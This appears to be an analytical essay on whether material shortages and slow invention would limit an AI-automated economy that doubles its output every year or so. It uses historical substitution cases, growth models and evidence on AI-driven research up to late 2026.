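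**Titanium** ore is plentiful, but turning it into metal is expensive. William Kroll developed the usual process in the 1930s, and DuPont began selling titanium made this way in 1948. The process works in slow batches and produces a spongy mass that has to be crushed and melted. Kroll expected electrolysis to replace it, as it had replaced an earlier process for making aluminium. Several companies tried electrolysis, including Dow and Howmet, which gave up in the early 1980s. Chemists at Cambridge announced a promising new method in 2000, but nearly all of the world's titanium is still made with Kroll's process.

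### What the dates can be used for

Replacements came fastest when a working method already existed at the time of the shortage. Synthetic rubber and dysprosium-saving magnets both reached volume production in about two years. Ammonia and flotation took about fifteen years because nobody had a practical process when the warning came. Long waits can also have commercial causes. In the case of taconite, mine owners had little reason to hurry while better ore was available.

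Research funding shows a similar difference between developing a method and discovering one. *Energy and Environmental Technology* (Popp, 2015) traced public money for energy research through scientific papers to the patents that cited them. New patent applications began about a year after the funding but continued for 13 years.

These cases are a biased sample. People write histories of ammonia because it worked, and they easily forget failed attempts to replace a material, so the average search for a replacement was probably slower and less successful than the table suggests. But the famous cases also overstate how often industry needed an invention, because people are less likely to remember shortages that manufacturers solved by switching to another familiar material.

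For rubber, dysprosium and open-pit mining, industry adapted methods that already worked somewhere. This is slower than building another identical factory but much faster than waiting for a discovery. These cases therefore don't fit the objection from scale, which assumes that new designs arrive at the pace of invention. Industry might still have to wait for a discovery before it could extract copper from ordinary rock or make a light magnet that matches neodymium.

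### Lags measured in doublings

In four years, an economy that grows at 2% a year expands by only about 8%. In an industrial explosion, the shortage would grow much more while engineers worked on it. If a programme takes *L* years and output doubles every *d* years, output grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) before the programme ends.

| Length of programme | Doubling every year | Doubling every 14 months | Doubling every two years |
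|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| 4 years | 16-fold | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| 7 years | 128-fold | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 15 years | 33,000-fold | 7,000-fold | 180-fold |

Engineers would therefore have to start work on a replacement several doublings of the economy before the old design failed. Suppose a design will fail when the economy is ten times its present size, and a replacement takes four years. If the economy doubles every two years, they must start when it is 2.5 times its present size. If it doubles every year, they would have to start before the expansion began.

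The expansion's slow start would allow more time to develop new technology. Binder's first doubling takes about four years and his second about two, after which output could double every 14 months. On that schedule, the economy would reach ten times its present size after about seven and a half years, and a hundred times after about eleven and a half. Programmes that took two to seven years, like those for rubber and open-pit mining, could be ready for a shortage that arrived when the economy had grown tenfold, if they began at the outset. A fifteen-year programme would be too late even for a shortage that arrived when it had grown a hundredfold.

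A replacement also has to grow from nothing to supply the whole market. By Denain and Rivière's figures, American synthetic rubber output grew by a factor of 4.65 a year during the war. At that pace, an industry that supplies 1% of a fixed market could supply all of it in three years. If the market doubled every 14 months, this would take almost five years. An automated economy might expand a new industry faster than wartime America did, but the expansion would still add to the time needed for development.

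### Whether planners could see a shortage coming

Geological shortages can often be foreseen years ahead. Crookes gave his warning 15 years before the first ammonia factory opened, and Minnesota's engineers knew that the rich iron ore was finite. Planners of an automated economy would have tables of what every industry uses and estimates of what is in the ground. They could work out roughly how many doublings each material would allow, as Binder has for oil and copper.

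They would still make mistakes. Chile's nitrate lasted far longer than Crookes feared, and the taconite plant of 1922 opened three decades too early. Reserves may be larger than anyone thinks, or a shortage may appear in a minor part that the tables do not list separately. Shortages with political causes are harder to predict. The American Civil War caught British mills unprepared, and export controls did the same to carmakers.

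Developing several replacements early would be sensible, even if some turned out to be unnecessary, because research costs little compared with a shortage. In the energy-intensive industries that Popp studied, firms spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent, while the median patent eventually saved $14.5 million worth of energy. These industries had a lot of energy to save, so the return would be lower in many others.

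High interest rates would not by themselves discourage such preparation if the economy grew as fast as money invested elsewhere. If both grew at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, a dollar of profit in four years would be worth less than ten cents today, but the market for the replacement would be more than ten times as large by then, which would cancel out the discount. Private firms would still have reason to hesitate if they expected competitors to copy the result.

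### If a replacement comes late

A late replacement would slow growth but need not stop it. Suppose every product needs some of a scarce input. Let its supply grow at a rate *r*, and let manufacturers reduce the amount they need per product at a rate *m*. Once the shortage takes hold, and any stockpile is gone, output can grow at

*g* = *r* + *m*

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that mines increase the supply of the input by 20% a year and manufacturers cut the amount they need by 10% a year, both as continuous rates. Output would then grow at 0.30 a year instead of 0.59, and would take 2.3 years to double. If the replacement arrived two years late, the economy would be 44% smaller than it would otherwise have been, or about one year behind where normal growth would have put it.

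A shortage would do less damage if only some products needed the scarce input. Governments and firms could also save it for the most important uses. During the rubber shortage, the United States rationed petrol and lowered the speed limit to 35 miles an hour, largely to make tyres last longer.

A sudden loss of supply is much worse than slow growth. It would make *r* negative in the formula, and output could fall, as it did in the British cotton mills. Hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or went on short time while inventors were still improving the gins.

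If the supply of an essential input could not grow, growth would depend entirely on using less of it in each product. Hassler and colleagues calculated what would happen to the American economy as fossil fuel became scarcer. Without new energy-saving technology, payments for fuel would eventually take up almost all of output. They estimate that such technology would let fuel's share settle at about 7% and consumption keep growing at about 1.9% a year, only slightly slower than before. That estimate assumes ordinary growth, which gives inventors decades to respond. At Binder's rate, manufacturers would have to halve the amount of the input in each product every 14 months to avoid slowing down.

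## Whether AI could invent as fast as it copies

Human inventors and engineers set the pace of every development programme described in the last section. If AI systems could design a new magnet or smelter in weeks, a shortage would hardly interrupt growth, and it would matter much less whether industry was copying or inventing.

Binder accepts that new ideas may become harder to find, but calls this "beside the point" because the yearly doublings he describes need no research. This holds only while existing designs are enough, and nobody has a design for extracting copper from ordinary rock at a tolerable cost.

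Shulman expects the difference to fade because invention would speed up too. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he cites studies in which thin solar cells in equatorial deserts take about eight months to generate as much energy as was used to make them. He thinks the energy supply could double in about a month if AI research then brought roughly another tenfold improvement.

By the payback formula given earlier, doubling in a month requires a payback time of about six weeks. Eight months is between five and six times as long, so Shulman's tenfold improvement leaves some room for the energy needed to build the factories. The 1.6 years that Binder calculates for today's solar farms is 13 times as long. Binder's redesigned solar power system would be fast enough, but nobody has built one.

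Shulman also draws on biology, where some organisms copy all their complicated machinery within days. His interviewer objected that larger and more complex animals grow more slowly. Shulman replied that this is partly because wild animals must find their food, and that well-fed farm chickens reach an enormous size in six weeks. People also spend years learning, whereas a trained AI system can be copied. These are good reasons to think fast-copying machinery is physically possible, but they don't show how long it would take to invent, and evolution took billions of years.

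In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar also expect invention to shorten the doubling time, though they think industry would speed up later and more slowly than AI. They estimate that robot technology now doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. The last phase they describe relies on atomically precise manufacturing, in which factories would build products atom by atom, and no such factory exists.

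Clancy expects the difference to persist because some steps in research take time no matter how clever the researcher is. Doctors must wait for a disease to progress, and rocket engineers must build and launch a rocket to learn why it explodes.

### How ideas get harder to find

Economists describe invention with an idea production function. Let *A* be the level of technology and *R* the amount of research effort, such as the number of researchers. In a common version, technology grows at the rate

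(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *θ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

where *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same result. The exponent *β* measures how much harder research becomes as technology improves.

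Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity was growing no faster.

In the long run, technology in this model grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of research effort. With *λ* set to 1, Bloom and his colleagues put *β* at 3.1 for the whole economy and 0.2 for chips. Doubling technology therefore takes about three doublings of research effort in the whole economy, but only a fifth of a doubling in chips. Davidson and Hadshar used these figures in their learning-curve estimates.

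Invention could still become very fast. If research effort grew at 0.59 a year along with Binder's automated economy, technology would eventually improve at 0.59/3.1, or about 19% a year. That is more than ten times the usual pace at the frontier but only a third of the growth rate from copying, so accumulation would matter more than invention at first, as it did in East Asia.

The weakness of this calculation is that its data come from decades when researchers had time to finish their tests. If AI multiplied research effort a thousandfold almost overnight, progress would initially be 1,000 times faster with *λ* at 1, 32 times faster at 0.5 and 5.6 times faster at 0.25. This is why Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone has an ambiguous effect, which depends on how far researchers can work in parallel.

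### When inventions speed up research

Better technology can also increase research effort, because better chips can run more AI researchers and a richer economy can pay for more laboratories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both effects in an economy where each research sector can use the others' inventions. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of research.

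A version with a single sector, simpler than theirs, shows how such a condition works. Suppose each doubling of technology multiplies research effort by 2^*q*, so that *R* is proportional to *A*^*q*. Putting this into the idea production function gives

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* ∝ *A*^(*λq* − *β*)

If *λq* is greater than *β*, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If *λq* is smaller, progress slows. If *λ* is 1, doubling the level of technology would have to increase research effort at least 8.6-fold to speed up progress across the whole economy (2^3.1 ≈ 8.6). For chips, a 15% increase would be enough (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15).

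This large difference is why the links between sectors matter. Chips and software can improve quickly and then supply more researchers to sectors where progress is harder. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the other sectors led to a singularity within six years, meaning that the growth rate became infinite in finite time. Real growth would run into physical limits first, so the result is better read as a sign that growth would keep accelerating.

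They also report that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But an idea production function measures effort rather than time, so it treats ten laboratories working for a month as roughly equivalent to one working for ten months. Clancy doubts this equivalence.

### Steps that thinking cannot shorten

Clancy explains his argument with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose inventing something takes many tasks and inventors can't skip any. If machines did half the tasks instantly, the other half would take people as long as before. If the displaced researchers retrained, they could double the workforce on the remaining tasks, but progress would be only twice as fast.

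He adds that this fits the last century. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, and each task also becomes 1% more laborious, the two effects cancel out and growth stays steady. Growth becomes explosive only if machines take over tasks much faster than that, or take over all of them.

Besiroglu replied that digital workers could be numerous enough to largely make up for the tasks AI couldn't do. Even if AI could do only 75% of tasks, he thought about ten times as many digital workers would have the same effect as doubling all human labour. This disagreement hardly matters for an industrial explosion, because both sides assume full automation. Clancy's point about time still applies, since even a robot that can paint a bridge without human help can't find out in a week how the paint will look after five winters.

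Suppose physical tests take up a share *p* of a project's time, and AI does the thinking *s* times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1/(*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

| Share of time spent on tests | Thinking 10 times as fast | Unlimited thinking speed | Unlimited thinking speed, and tests four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 40 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 8 times |
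| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 4.4 times |

If tests take up half of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the project's speed. A four-year programme would take two years, and an economy that doubled every 14 months would grow threefold in that time, rather than 11-fold over four years. This helps, but it doesn't make invention as fast as copying. The last column shows that once thinking is fast, nearly all further gains in speed must come from quicker tests.

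The table gives the speed of a single project, but the rate of invention also depends on how many projects run at once. An economy with a hundred times as many engineers and laboratories could run a hundred times as many projects. Ten independent improvements to a solar panel that each need a year of testing could all be ready after one year, but they would take ten years if each depended on test results from the last.

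### Making the tests quicker

In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu suggested launching tens or hundreds of rockets at nearly the same time instead of one a year. Testing in parallel could save a lot of time. Suppose each candidate for a new alloy has a 1% chance of working and takes a month to test. One laboratory testing candidates in turn would need about eight years on average to find one that works. Three hundred laboratories testing one candidate each would have a 95% chance of success within a month. They would run about three times as many tests but finish in about a hundredth of the time.

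Robots could build those laboratories, so the number of tests could at least grow with the rest of industry. Running 300 tests at once, which a company today might reject as wasteful, would cost little compared with a shortage that slowed the whole economy.

Parallel tests work well for searches like Bosch's for an ammonia catalyst. They can't replace a long test, because five machines that each run for one year don't show what happens to a machine in its fifth year. Engineers often speed up wear by making the conditions harsher. Solar manufacturers, for example, test panels for 1,000 hours at 85°C in very humid air. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise. By that rule, a panel that normally runs at 45°C would age about 16 times as fast at 85°C, so five years of wear would take less than four months. But this is useful only if the heat causes the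 same kinds of failure as ordinary use.

Besiroglu also expected AI to choose more informative experiments and to replace some experiments with simulations. A 2020 battery study provides good evidence for the first idea. Peter Attia, Aditya Grover and colleagues wanted to find the fast-charging methods that wore out lithium batteries least. Their software predicted each battery's life from its early charging cycles and then chose which of 224 methods to test next. The search took 16 days, while running every test to the end would have taken more than 500. But the researchers had trained the software on data from similar batteries already run to failure, and a new kind of battery would need its own set of long tests first.

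The short-lived equipment that suits a fast-growing economy would also need shorter tests. If a solar panel only has to last a year, nobody needs to test how it would hold up after 25 years.

Clancy thought many of these replies were speculative, and his argument didn't depend on any single bottleneck. Besiroglu ended by saying that any probability between 25% and 75% struck a reasonable balance.

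A later attempt to model bottlenecks gives Clancy's view limited support. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, an economic model by Epoch AI. Potlogea and Ho added investors' doubts, weaker incentives for research and an assumption that displaced workers never change jobs. The model still predicted world growth of 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. But GATE leaves out robotics and general improvements in productivity, so it is weak evidence of how fast industry could invent. Its default settings also gave growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely.

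### Learning more from each machine

AI might also learn more than people do from each machine it builds. Davidson's intuition is that a superintelligent AI might learn ten times as much from each robot. He thinks this would be a one-time gain. AI would know after 10 billion robots what people would have learned from 100 billion, and costs would then keep falling along the same learning curve. If costs halve with every three doublings of experience, a tenfold gain would slightly more than halve them.

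A reader of Davidson's work objected that greater intelligence should make the curve itself steeper. Modern engineers can build a sound rope bridge on the first try, while earlier societies might have needed a thousand failures to learn how. Davidson granted that AI might find far better ways of organising research than ours, perhaps learning thousands of times as much from each unit. If these gains arrived gradually, they would look like a steeper curve for a while.

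Each may be right about different products. Engineers can get a bridge right the first time because they have good theories of loads and materials, but they have no comparable theory of how a new furnace lining will crack.

### What AI had discovered by late 2026

Mathematics needs no physical work, and AI has transformed it within months. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were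 resolved between 1992 and 2025.

If industrial research went the same way, the premise of the objection from scale, that new designs arrive slowly, would be false. But there are reasons to expect it to go differently. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to follow. More importantly, mathematicians can check an answer cheaply. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes that methods which generate and score huge numbers of candidates have worked where checking costs almost nothing. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. The same is true of most work on metals and batteries.

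Surveys of scientists show less dramatic gains. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. If they work 50 hours a week, that makes them about 16% faster. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. We would expect this if AI speeds up thinking more than testing. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall likewise reports that AI has helped less in the laboratory.

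Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. So these studies mostly measure AI as an assistant to people who still do their own experiments. They are good evidence about where the delays are now, but weak evidence about an economy where robots could run the experiments.

Automated laboratories are closer to that case. In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture of catalysts six times as active as the one it started with. In 2023, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The software had misread some of the results.

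In the same year, Google DeepMind used AI to predict about 380,000 stable crystals that nobody had listed before. Trying to make all of them would take about 300 years at the A-Lab's pace, but a thousand such laboratories could try them all in under four months. The backlog that scientists complain of could shrink quickly if robots built enough laboratories, at least for materials that are easy to make in small amounts.

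A material that works in the laboratory is still far from being a product. In January 2024, Microsoft and an American government laboratory announced a battery material that could use up to 70% less lithium. AI had taken about 80 hours to narrow 32 million candidates to 18, but the chemists then needed months to make and test one. In June 2024, the British company Materials Nexus announced a magnet without rare earths that it had designed with AI in three months. When they were announced, both were laboratory materials that no factory was making in volume.

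AI designs have reached production where simulation is reliable. Google said in 2024 that it had used its AlphaChip system to lay out parts of every generation of its AI processors since 2020. Software can calculate a layout's wire lengths and signal timing, so AlphaChip could try thousands of layouts before anyone made a chip.

The AI in these experiments was primitive by the standards of late 2026. Newer systems would presumably choose better candidates and misread fewer results, but the samples would still need just as long in the furnace.

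### Mines, smelters and power plants

The inventions that a much larger economy might need differ in how much a small sample can reveal.

| New design | What a small sample can show | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong magnet without neodymium | Its strength, within days | Ageing in hot motors, and finding a way to make it by the tonne |
| Solar cell with copper instead of silver | Its efficiency, within days | Proof that it lasts outdoors |
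| Aluminium from clay | Whether the chemistry works | Pilot plants, corrosion and waste |
| Copper from ordinary rock | Whether the chemistry works | Pilot plants, and handling enormous amounts of rock |

AI should help most with magnets and solar cells. Robots can make and measure thousands of small samples, and a solar farm consists of many identical panels, so a panel that works alone will mostly work in a large array. Nuclear reactors are much harder to improve quickly, because engineers need to know what years of radiation do to the fuel and steel.

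In mining and metals, a process that works in the laboratory may fail in a factory. A furnace ten times as wide, deep and tall has 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the surface area. It loses heat more slowly relative to its volume, so a reaction that was easy to control may overheat. Engineers therefore build a pilot plant, find out what goes wrong, and then build a larger one. The Swedish companies behind HYBRIT, a way to make iron with hydrogen instead of coal, started the project in 2016, opened a pilot plant in 2020 and reported on its trials in 2024.

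Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a process needs three plants of increasing size, and that each takes a year to build and a year to test. That is six years, during which an economy doubling every 14 months would grow about 35-fold. If robots built each plant in three months, and better instruments and round-the-clock work cut each plant's testing to six months, all three would take two and a quarter years, and the economy would grow about fourfold in that time. Unlimited thinking speed would hardly shorten the process further, because the original six years included almost no time for thinking.

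Engineers could save more time by building all three sizes at once and accepting that some would fail. They could also stop at the smallest size that worked and build thousands of copies. Companies prefer large plants partly because they need fewer workers per tonne, an advantage that would disappear if robots did the work. Small furnaces would waste more heat and need more steel for each tonne they produced. But builders in a hurry might accept that, because copying an inefficient design could be quicker than waiting for a better one.

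Shulman argues that better mining technology has so far let companies turn to poorer ores before shortages became serious. This fairly describes the history of copper, but flotation took about 15 years to reach large copper mills. If AI and robots made a similar change five times as fast, it would take three years, or about two and a half doublings at Binder's rate. AI could make many shortages brief, but it would still have to start work on new mines and smelters before the old designs failed.
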